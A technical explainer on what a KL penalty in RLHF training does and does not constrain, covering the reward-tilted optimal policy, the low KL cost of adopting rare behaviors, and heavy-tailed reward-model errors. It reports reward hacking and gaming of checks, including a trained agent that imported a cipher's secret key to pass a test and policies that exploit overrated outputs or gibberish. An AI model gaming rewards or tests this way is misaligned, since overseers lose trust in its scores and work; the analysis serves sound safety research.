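# What a KL penalty leaves unconstrained: rare reference behaviors and unseen prompts

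## What the KL penalty measures and what it is meant to prevent

Developers add a KL penalty to a language model's training objective to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. They use it during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces responses, receives a numerical score for each one, and shifts toward the kinds of response that scored well. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned general text predictors into chat assistants, where its main purpose is to limit the damage when the score is wrong.

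### The parts of the objective

Suppose a company wants to train a chat assistant, starting from a model that can already imitate good answers. A user's question, such as how to remove limescale from a kettle, is the *prompt*, x. For each prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible *response*, y, and the software draws one response at random using those probabilities. A *policy* is a rule that assigns these probabilities, and π(y | x) is the probability of response y after prompt x. The company freezes one copy of the starting model, the *reference policy* π_ref, and continues training another copy.

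Training needs a score for every response, and people cannot rate millions of responses during training. So the company collects a limited number of comparisons, in which raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and fits a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) stress that the resulting score is a proxy, based on a finite set of comparisons, which training then treats as the goal itself.

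With r(x, y) for the reward model's score, the company trains the policy to maximize

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big)$$

The outer average is over the training prompts, D, and the inner average is over the policy's own responses. The coefficient β sets the reward penalty per unit of divergence.

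### What the divergence counts

For a single prompt, the divergence is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Developers estimate the KL divergence by sampling because there are too many possible responses to sum over. Lambert describes the method in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. The current policy generates a response, then the policy and the reference model each compute the log-probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. The estimate is the difference between the two models' totals.

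With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in *nats*. One nat corresponds to a probability ratio of e, about 2.7, and 10 nats to a ratio of about 22,000. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. If the reference gives two answers to the kettle question equally often and the trained policy gives only the first, the policy's divergence from the reference is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference's responses, is infinite because the policy never gives the second answer. The usual penalty can therefore stay small when the policy drops some of the reference's behaviors, but it grows large when the policy often gives responses that the reference would hardly ever give.

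A reported KL figure may cover a single token or a whole episode, and the difference matters. The log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, and for an agent that takes many actions, the sum runs over the entire episode. The objective above uses this *whole-episode KL*. Some training logs show the average per token instead, which can look small even when the total is large. For example, 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens adds up to 10 nats. The average also doesn't distinguish a thousand slight changes of wording from one decisive token that the policy has made 22,000 times more likely.

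A *KL budget* replaces the penalty with a fixed upper limit on the divergence, measured in nats, and training maximizes reward within that limit. When the limit binds, there is normally a β that gives the same optimal policy. In practice, though, a penalty sets no ceiling on the divergence, so a large enough reward can justify any finite amount of it, whereas a budget's limit holds however large the reward grows.

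Early practice mixed the two. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10*, from a course built on the same textbook, that the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target divergence and adjusted β automatically. Each update changed β by at most 2%, raising it when the measured KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same divergence, so they could be compared. Later practice returned to a small constant β, which one widely used open code base sets at 0.05.

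### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution if the policy is free to choose any distribution for each prompt. Put the reward inside the logarithm and collect terms. For one prompt x,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

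$$\text{where}\quad \pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. To get π\*, we multiply the reference's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and rescale so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference".

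To illustrate the size of the tilt with invented numbers, suppose the reference model answers the kettle question briefly and correctly 60% of the time, with padding 30% of the time, and with flattery of the user 10% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model has the common flaw of rewarding padding and flattery, and scores these answers 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

| | Brief | Padded | Flattering | KL from reference |
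|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 5 | 54% | 33% | 13% | 0.01 nats |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 0.30 nats |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.06 nats |

Without the penalty, the optimal policy would always produce flattery. The penalty limits how much the reward model's mistake changes the policy, but it does not correct the mistake.

Under this formula, the optimal policy keeps the reference's relative odds between responses with equal rewards. It also gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference, whatever its reward. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states the matching condition that the KL divergence is finite only if the policy gives zero probability wherever the reference does.

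This guarantee has little to apply to in an ordinary language model, which gives few outputs a probability of exactly zero. The last step of the model's computation turns finite scores into probabilities through an exponential function, which is always positive. Threats, nonsense and working malware therefore all have some probability after the kettle question, however tiny. In practice, the protection has to come from small probabilities.

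### The case for staying close

The reward model is trained on raters' comparisons of responses, typically ones written by the starting model or related models, and it has to extrapolate to other kinds of text. Optimization makes this worse because the policy produces different responses as it changes, which changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. Wang and colleagues call this problem decision-dependent. A policy optimized for high scores will tend to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly.

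The standard demonstration is a controlled 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, who trained policies against a proxy reward model and judged the results with a stronger "gold" one. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. The score that developers watch during training can therefore improve while the assistant gets worse. In bad cases the decline is easy to see. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language, excessive special characters, and fluent mathematical reasoning that ends in a wildly wrong answer. Such text is improbable under the reference, so penalizing improbable text is a reasonable defense.

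A more principled reading treats the penalty as Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule starts from a prior distribution, multiplies each possibility by how well it accounts for the evidence, and rescales. The formula for π\* has the same form, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(reward/β) in place of the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. If one response scores β points higher than another, the update multiplies its odds relative to the other by e. Maximizing J then amounts to variational inference, the search for a tractable distribution as close as possible to a posterior that can be written down but not easily sampled from. On this view, β expresses how much the reward should count relative to everything the reference has learned about good text.

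Some alignment researchers don't accept that this makes the anchor desirable in itself. They argue that a model meant to act should pick the action that looks best, and that spreading probability over worse actions has no value of its own. A developer who wants varied answers can reward variety directly. These critics see closeness to the reference as a practical way to keep the policy exploring and to stop it from changing faster than the reward model can follow. Defenders reply that feedback on hard questions may never become good enough to optimize without restraint, and that staying close to existing data is then one of the few protections available.

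The defenders seem right about today's learned rewards. But the Bayesian reading supports less than it may seem to, because a posterior is only as accurate as its prior and evidence. If the reward model overrates a response, the error counts in the formula as strong evidence for that response.

Wang and colleagues object that anchoring the policy to the reference can also suppress valuable improvement, since a response much better than anything the reference usually writes is just as improbable as a bad one. They leave out the explicit KL penalty and instead modify the reward to hedge against errors in the reward model. Their best version reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training algorithms. This result comes from one benchmark, but it shows that a KL penalty is not the only way to deal with a flawed reward.

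### Where developers use the penalty in 2026

The KL penalty is still the default in training on learned rewards, and Lambert describes it as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026. It is less common when a program can check the reward, such as whether code passes its tests. Many recipes for reasoning models had already dropped the penalty, and several recent recipes for agents, which use software tools to work through a task over many steps, also omit it.

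*GLM-5* (2026), which describes a model for coding and agent work, removes the KL term from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". That stage covers mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) presents a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, trained with extensive reinforcement learning on agent tasks. According to Lambert, the company's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use no KL penalty or reference policy.

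In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to carry out tasks using terminal commands. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 training steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but led to lower reward than training without it, so they removed the penalty (β = 0) and stabilized training by other means.

Those other means also limit divergence, but from a very recent copy of the policy rather than from the model where training began. In large-scale agent training, one set of machines generates the episodes while another updates the model, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token. The GLM-5 team discards the training signal from tokens where the two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two, and Ivison and colleagues use a similar filter. Under either filter, hundreds of small permitted updates can still add up to a large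 divergence from the original model.

A later stage of training can also pull the model back toward a fixed model. GLM-5's training ends with distillation, in which the model learns to match its own earlier checkpoints on responses that it generates itself. The training signal is the log-ratio between the checkpoint's probability and the current model's, so this stage in effect minimizes a KL divergence toward those checkpoints. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a comparable stage with several specialist models as teachers, in which the developers omit both the task rewards and the KL term toward a reference. So "no KL penalty" describes only one stage of training, and it does not always mean that nothing keeps the model close to a fixed one.

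Lambert attributes the shift to checkable rewards being much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. That is plausible, though the checks can be poor. In a later revision of their paper, Ivison and colleagues had a language model review their original 14,601 training tasks, and it judged that 76% had tests too weak to establish that the task was complete. The team acted on this estimate by repairing or discarding most of the tasks. They also found two clear cases of cheating when they tested their trained 9-billion-parameter model, both of which scored zero. In one, the agent imported the secret key to a cipher it was supposed to break.

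The KL penalty remains the usual safeguard for an assistant that learns from human preferences, so how much it can guarantee matters in practice. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities and does not rule out anything the reference might do, however rarely. The objective also averages only over the prompts in D. Wang and colleagues, like many theorists, use D for both the prompts seen in training and those seen in later use, but a company has only the training prompts when it trains. This leaves open what happens to responses that the reference policy gives rarely and what happens on prompts outside D.

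## How much KL a rare behavior costs

A KL penalty penalizes rare behaviors, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. If the reference policy shows a behavior in one response out of 1,000, another policy can show it every time at a divergence of 6.9 nats. If the behavior is a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, the divergence only doubles, to 13.8 nats. This calculation considers only whether each response shows the behavior.

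### Sorting responses into two classes

Suppose the kettle question is in English and the reference model very occasionally answers in French. Let B be the set of all French answers. The reference gives this set a total probability of p, and the trained policy gives it q. Each model's probability for a particular French answer is then its total for B multiplied by that answer's share within B. Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence, and doing the same for the answers outside B, gives

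$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=d(q,p)+q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{B}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref},B})+(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\bar B}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref},\bar B})$$

$$\text{where}\quad d(q,p)=q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Here π_B is the policy's distribution over French answers only, and B̄ stands for all other answers. A KL divergence is never negative, so the total divergence is at least d(q, p).

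This follows from the data-processing inequality, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) describe in *Fano's inequality for random variables* as the principle that transforming data can only make two distributions harder to tell apart. Here the transformation reduces the text of the answer to a yes or no. They also show that the inequality still holds when p, q and the divergence are all averaged over many prompts.

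### The cheapest way to adopt a behavior

A policy reaches the lower bound if it multiplies the probability of every French answer by q/p and that of every other answer by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The relative odds within each class then match the reference's, so the KL is exactly d(q, p). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) and *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) both prove that this reweighting gives the smallest KL for a given q. Their two classes are correct and incorrect solutions to a problem, but the proofs work for any two classes, whether or not the behavior is desirable.

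When q reaches 1, the expression reduces to log(1/p). The policy is then the reference conditioned on the behavior, so it always answers in French, with the same distribution over French answers as the reference. The table shows this KL and the highest q a policy can reach under a smaller KL limit.

| Probability under the reference (p) | Price of full adoption | Highest q with 2 nats | With 5 nats | With 10 nats |
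|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 39% | 80% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 18% | 41% | 76% |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 nats | 8% | 20% | 39% |
| 1 in 10^100 | 230 nats | 0.9% | 2.2% | 4.4% |

A budget of 10 nats is just enough for full adoption of a behavior that the reference shows once in about 22,000 responses. A budget far below what full adoption requires can still make a rare behavior common. With 2 nats, a behavior that the reference shows once in 1,000 responses can appear in 39% of responses.

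Small increases in a behavior's frequency add even less KL. Raising a behavior from one in a million to one in 1,000 adds only 0.006 nats, because the divergence averages the log-ratio over the policy's own responses, and only one in 1,000 of them has a large log-ratio.

The KL that a rare behavior requires can fall when developers replace the reference during training. ProRL, a family of small reasoning models that Wu and colleagues study, was trained with a KL penalty, but the reference was periodically reset. Suppose a behavior rises from one in a million to one in 1,000 before the current policy becomes the new reference. Full adoption then requires 6.9 nats of KL from the new reference, instead of 13.8 from the original. The KL measured after the reset doesn't include the earlier increase.

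### What a fixed penalty allows

Under a penalty, the result depends on how much reward the behavior brings. If every French answer scores Δ points more than every other answer, the formula for the optimal policy gives these odds of a French answer:

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If p is one in a million and β = 0.1, a gain of 1 point multiplies the odds of a French answer by e^10, or about 22,000, and the policy answers in French about 2% of the time. A gain of 2 points multiplies the odds by e^20, or about 485 million, and the share rises to 99.8%. The policy answers in French half the time when the gain is about 1.38, which is β times log(1/p). A developer who had tested the penalty with a gain of 1 might conclude that it keeps French answers rare, although doubling the gain would make almost every answer French.

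Halving β has the same effect as doubling the gain. With a pass-or-fail reward worth 1 point and β = 0.05, a way of passing that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model would therefore also reach 99.8% probability, if the penalty applies to the KL over the whole episode.

A given β can thus restrain a behavior in one model and let it become dominant in another. Dymetman calculates the β at which 90% of responses would pass a check. It is 0.45 for a model that starts at 50% and 0.23 for one that starts at 10%. The same formula gives 0.06 for a model that starts at one in a million. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues had similar difficulty tuning a constant penalty in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024). Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty had little effect. A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning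 at all, so they switched to a fixed KL budget.

Real rewards also vary within a class, and the highest-scoring answers matter far more than the average. Suppose only one French answer in ten earns the extra 2 points. The average gain is 0.2, which would hardly matter at β = 0.1 if every French answer received it. But the exponential applies to each answer's own reward, so the high-scoring tenth, with a starting probability of one in 10 million, still makes up about 98% of the policy's responses. A low average score for a type of behavior is therefore weak evidence that training won't amplify it.

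Some training algorithms make the gain larger than the difference in raw reward. GRPO generates a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards, when a fraction s of responses pass, the gap between the rewards for passing and failing becomes about 1/√(s(1 − s)) instead of 1. If one response in 1,000 passes, the gap is about 32.

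Even a heavy penalty (β = 5) is then weak at first. By Mroueh's formula, one exact update would raise the pass rate from 0.1% to about 35%, whereas the unscaled reward would raise it only to 0.12%. The gap between the scaled rewards for passing and failing shrinks once passing is common, so the next update would undo nearly all of the gain. In Mroueh's simulation of this case, the pass rate does not settle. The formula assumes that each update finds the exact optimum, but real training doesn't. Still, it shows that we can't interpret β without knowing how the algorithm scales rewards.

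### Why the cost can fall at the start

The price covers a whole episode, and the policy does not have to pay it evenly. Averaging the sum of the token log-ratios over the policy's responses gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here y_{<t} stands for the tokens before position t. Both models receive these tokens, which the policy generated. Once they have changed the context, the reference may predict the rest of the behavior by itself, and then the later terms in the sum are close to zero.

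For full adoption at the lowest price, we can say exactly where the cost falls. Let h_t be the probability that the reference would end up with a French answer if it continued from the first t tokens. Before the first token, h_0 equals p. The cheapest policy is the reference conditioned on a French answer, and by Bayes' rule its log-ratio at each token is

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\log\frac{h_t}{h_{t-1}}$$

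When these terms are summed over the response, all but the first and last values of h cancel, leaving log(1/p). The KL grows wherever the reference's chance of a French answer rises. Suppose that p is one in 22,000 and that the opening word, "Pour", raises the chance to one in ten. That word contributes 7.7 nats. If the next few words make French practically certain, they contribute the other 2.3, and the remaining text adds almost nothing. A policy that has switched completely to French therefore averages 0.01 nats per token over a 1,000-token response.

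Some behaviors add KL throughout the response. Suppose the policy has to avoid the letter *e*, and at every token the reference has a 10% chance of using it, whatever came before. The reference's chance of avoiding it for 1,000 tokens is 0.9^1000, so always avoiding it adds about 105 nats of KL, spread evenly over the response. For the increase to happen only once, the context must help to sustain the behavior, as it does for a language, a format, a persona or a plan that the model has already written down.

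Cohen and colleagues saw this kind of upfront KL penalty when a model playing a teacher learned to say nothing. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) offers less direct evidence. It compares the probabilities that models gave to 1,530 valid continuations early and late in training on arithmetic problems with several valid solutions. The largest single-token drop in probability was on the first number, which determines the type of solution.

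The experimenters then inserted a short opening of a valid solution into the model's own failed attempts, and the model completed 17.6% of these attempts correctly. Shorter cues without arithmetic had no such effect. Most of the attempts still failed, and the experiment measured only solutions the model was abandoning, not ones it was adopting. But the result suggests that training can change which path a model takes while largely preserving its ability to continue along another.

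This unevenness is a reason to consider total KL divergence instead of the per-token average, as Cohen and colleagues advise developers to do. Over an agent's episode of 10,000 tokens, a limit of 0.01 nats per token allows a total of 100 nats, which is enough to fully adopt a behavior with a probability of about 4 in 10^44 under the reference model.

### Conditions for adoption

Whether training produces a behavior that the penalty permits depends first on whether the optimizer finds it. Reinforcement learning generally learns from responses that the policy generates, and a behavior with a probability of one in a million needs about 690,000 samples for an even chance of appearing at least once. When every response in a GRPO group fails, the rewards are all equal and the group provides no reward signal. In an example run that Lambert shows, with about a million episodes, a policy that stayed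 at the reference would show a one-in-a-million behavior about once and a one-in-22,000 behavior about 45 times.

Experiments confirm that when the reference model never solves a question in sampled attempts, the trained model often doesn't either. Mroueh trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics, using GRPO with β = 0.1. Its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but changed little where the reference's measured success rate was zero. Wu and colleagues compared one of the ProRL models with its starting model on 3,404 questions, mostly with thousands of attempts at each. The starting model never solved 841 of them, and the trained model solved only 48 of those. The trained model also failed on 175 questions that the starting model had solved at least once.

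Training may still reach a rarely sampled behavior, however, because the optimizer may be able to find it in steps. If answers with a single French word earn slightly more reward, training can make them common, and longer French passages will then appear more often in the samples. A clean test also doesn't rule out a rare behavior. Wu and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 independent samples contain no example of a behavior, its probability could still be as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence. Always producing a behavior with that probability requires only 7.9 nats of KL.

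The reward also has to favor the behavior, and a mistaken check can make it do so. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with unreliable checks by sorting responses into good and bad. If the check passes bad answers more often than good ones, training moves probability toward the bad answers. A KL penalty stops this shift before it is complete but does not reverse its direction.

The KL also depends on p, which can be extremely small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for strings of tokens that a reward model would score highly. The best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under their reference chat model, or roughly −10 for each of its 133 tokens. Using it in just 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The same increase in KL could raise the reward far more if it came from making ordinary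 high-scoring answers more likely. This limits the argument, but the result is for one exact string. A behavior such as answering in French covers an enormous number of strings, and their probabilities add up.

The minimum KL divergence is log(1/p), but a real network may diverge more. Dymetman illustrates this with three-token sequences that pass a check when the first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token without access to the first, so it cannot reproduce the reference's distribution over the nine valid sequences. With β = 0.1, it put 97% of its probability on one of them, which added to the divergence. Large language models are much more flexible than this toy policy, so they may come closer to the minimum, but they aren't guaranteed to reach it.

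### What the penalty does guarantee

If a model's KL divergence from the reference is finite, the model can't produce anything that has probability zero under the reference. Cohen and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, another common measure. Exact zeros are rare in ordinary language models, but developers can create them by masking tokens, or blocking the model from choosing them. Masking reliably bans particular tokens, but it is much harder to ban a behavior that the model can express in many different words.

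For behaviors with nonzero probability, a budget of K nats sets a ceiling. Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive a simple version from the two-class bound, which in the present notation is

$$q\;\le\;\frac{K+\log 2}{\log(1/p)}$$

With K = 2 and p = 1/1,000, this gives a ceiling of 39%, almost the same as the exact value. For the string Kwa and colleagues found, a budget of 10 nats gives a ceiling of 0.8%. The ceiling holds for any reward and any optimizer, including one that finds every rare behavior.

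Its weakness is that the ceiling falls very slowly as p shrinks. Halving the ceiling requires squaring p, such as from one in a million to one in a trillion. A cap on the probability ratio, one of the alternatives to a KL penalty, would be much stricter here. A cap of 1,000 would hold a one-in-a-million behavior to one in 1,000. A KL budget would have to be about 0.08 nats to keep the same behavior below 1%, which leaves little room for useful training. In the kettle example with three kinds of answer, the optimal policy at β = 1 had already moved 0.30 nats from the reference.

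## Rare outputs with very large reward errors

Making a rare behavior common takes several nats of KL. But a behavior can distort training while staying rare if the reward model overrates it badly enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues prove that, for some reward distributions, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount while its KL from the reference model stays close to zero and its answers get no better.

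### Utility, error and tails

For a response from the reference policy, let U be the measured reward and V the *true utility*, meaning how good the response really is. The difference between them is the error, X, so

$$U=V+X$$

If a flattering answer about the kettle deserves a score of 1 and the reward model gives it 3, the error is 2. Training can raise U by raising V, X or both, depending largely on how often very large errors occur.

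A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. That is, if F̄(t) is the probability of a value above t, then e^{st}F̄(t) grows without limit as t increases, for every s > 0. Other distributions are *light-tailed*. The normal distribution has a very light tail, and the probability of a value more than 10 standard deviations above its mean is about one in 10^23. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails, because huge gains and losses occur far more often than they would under a normal distribution.

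### Large rewards for almost no KL

Suppose that, for any t above 1, the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². Its average reward is 2, and one response in 100 million scores above 10,000. Now suppose another policy raises the probability of these scores to 10/t, or one response in 1,000, and otherwise keeps the reference's relative odds. These responses add at least 10 points to the average reward. The actual gain is about 20, because their average score is 20,000. By the two-class formula, the KL is only

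$$0.001\,\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}}+0.999\,\log\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-8}}\approx 0.01\ \text{nats}$$

The KL falls further if the policy uses rarer and more extreme responses. The table compares this reward with one that has an exponential tail, where a reference response's reward exceeds t with probability e^{−t}. In every row, the policy raises the probability of exceeding t to 10/t.

| Threshold t | Responses above t | KL with the 1/t² tail | KL with the exponential tail |
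|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |

The average reward rises by about 20 points in each row with the heavy tail, and by about 10 points with the exponential tail.

The general proof works the same way. Raising the probability of exceeding t to c/t adds at least about c to the average reward, and the KL is at most (c/t) log(1/F̄(t)). With a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks toward zero as t increases, while the gain remains at least about c. This gives Theorem 1: for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with a mean as high as we like and a KL divergence from the original as small as we like.

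Theorem 3 extends this to language models. A model writes by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text. We can therefore multiply the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by one factor and those of all other responses by another, then compute the next-token probabilities that produce this distribution.

Theorem 2 shows that the average of a light-tailed quantity, by contrast, can rise only by a limited amount at a fixed KL, and that this limit shrinks to zero as the KL does. For a normal distribution, K nats can raise the average by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is 0.14 for 0.01 nats. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL has almost the same average utility as the reference, so nearly all the reward it gains is error. This part of the argument does not require error and utility to be independent.

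Strengthening the penalty does not help against such a reward, because the average of exp(U/β) under the reference is infinite for every β. The formula for the optimal policy therefore cannot be normalized, and the training objective has no maximum. A small KL budget still keeps the extreme responses rare, but it does not limit how much they add to the average reward.

### From possible policies to trained ones

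The theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues describe other high-scoring policies too, and think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing, in which case utility could also grow. As with any rare behavior, training must also sample the extreme responses before it can reinforce them.

These policies might be hard to notice from their behavior, since they nearly always act like the reference. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post about the same results, objected that the rare responses would be easy to spot as outliers in the training rewards. The authors accepted this and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but they remained concerned about future training in which developers could not inspect the rewards so easily.

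To see the effect in training, Kwa and colleagues used PPO to train a billion-parameter model on a deliberately faulty reward. The reward was a reward model's score, which they treated as the true utility, plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the KL penalty toward a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the model filled its responses with the word, and the measured reward passed a billion.

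This failure was easier to see than the one in the theorem, where extreme outputs stay rare. It was also easier for the optimizer to find, because each additional "the" could raise the reward. It still shows that an adaptive KL penalty can fail when the reward has a heavy-tailed error, although the experimenters note that clipping the reward would have prevented this failure.

### When light-tailed error is harmless

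Theorem 4 gives a much more favorable result. If utility and error are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as β approaches zero.

This follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), or exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If the error X is independent of the utility V, exp(X/β) has the same average at every level of utility, so the policy's utility has the same distribution as if the reward contained no error.

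For example, suppose utility and error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 1, the average utility and the average error each rise by 1 point, for 1 nat of KL. At β = 0.5, each rises by 2 points, for 4 nats. Half of the KL goes into error, but utility still improves. (The argument needs tails that fall faster than any exponential, as the normal's do. With an exactly exponential tail, there is no optimal policy once β is small enough.)

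Under the independence assumption, the reward model would overrate bad answers no more than good ones. That is unlikely for a model that rewards padding and flattery, and Kwa calls the assumption "pretty unrealistic" in the comments on the post.

It is also hard to replace with something weaker. Kwa and colleagues consider a reward whose errors average zero at every level of utility. Utility has a standard normal distribution. Responses with utility between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and the others have no error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors. If we select responses above an ever higher threshold, their average utility approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but the responses most likely to pass a very high threshold are those with utility near 1.)

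Optimization can even reduce utility when utility and error are negatively correlated. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies correlated, normally distributed utility and error. When utility varies more than error, selecting for higher reward keeps raising utility. But if error varies more, with variances of 1 for utility and 4 for error and a covariance of −1.5, the same formula gives a loss of a quarter of a point of utility for each additional point of reward.

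Measurements suggest that unequal variation is common. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used several leading reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a larger variance. The study concerns best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. When the scores of wrong answers vary more, a larger N can help at first and then do harm, even if all the scores are normally distributed.

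A KL penalty has the same weakness. Suppose half of the reference's answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones. Under the optimal policy, 67% of answers are correct at β = 0.7, but fewer than 3% are correct at β = 0.2. Light tails limit how much reward a policy can gain for a given KL, but the gain may still come from worse answers.

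### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They could measure only the reward, not its error, because nobody can observe true utility directly. But a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error, because heavy tails in utility and error would rarely cancel.

Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens from Llama 2 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy. The team compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions. They also used the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how slowly the tail falls. The estimate should settle at a stable value if the tail is heavy.

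Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier and a tail somewhat heavier than a normal distribution's.

Because 16,000 samples can miss rarer responses, the team also searched for high-scoring text directly, using an algorithm that changes tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 rounds, the best sequence, which is the very improbable string discussed earlier, scored 2.24, while Llama's text averaged 0.33. Using that string in 1% of responses would require a KL of 13.35 nats and add only about 0.019 to the average reward. (The paper gives the gain as 0.02571, but the numbers it multiplies, 0.01 and 2.2377 − 0.3329, give 0.019.) With the same KL, a policy could instead draw every response from the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses.

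The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it cannot rule out much larger errors. Later attacks have found larger errors. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find meaningless token sequences that score highly. Their target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The sequences found by their two methods scored 33.64 and 43.78 on average, while reference answers by GPT-5 averaged 17.48.

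These errors are serious but much smaller than the ones in the worked example. Replacing 1% of answers at GPT-5's level with the higher-scoring gibberish would raise the average by only about 0.26 points. The attack also changes how tokens pass from one model to the other, which ordinary training doesn't do.

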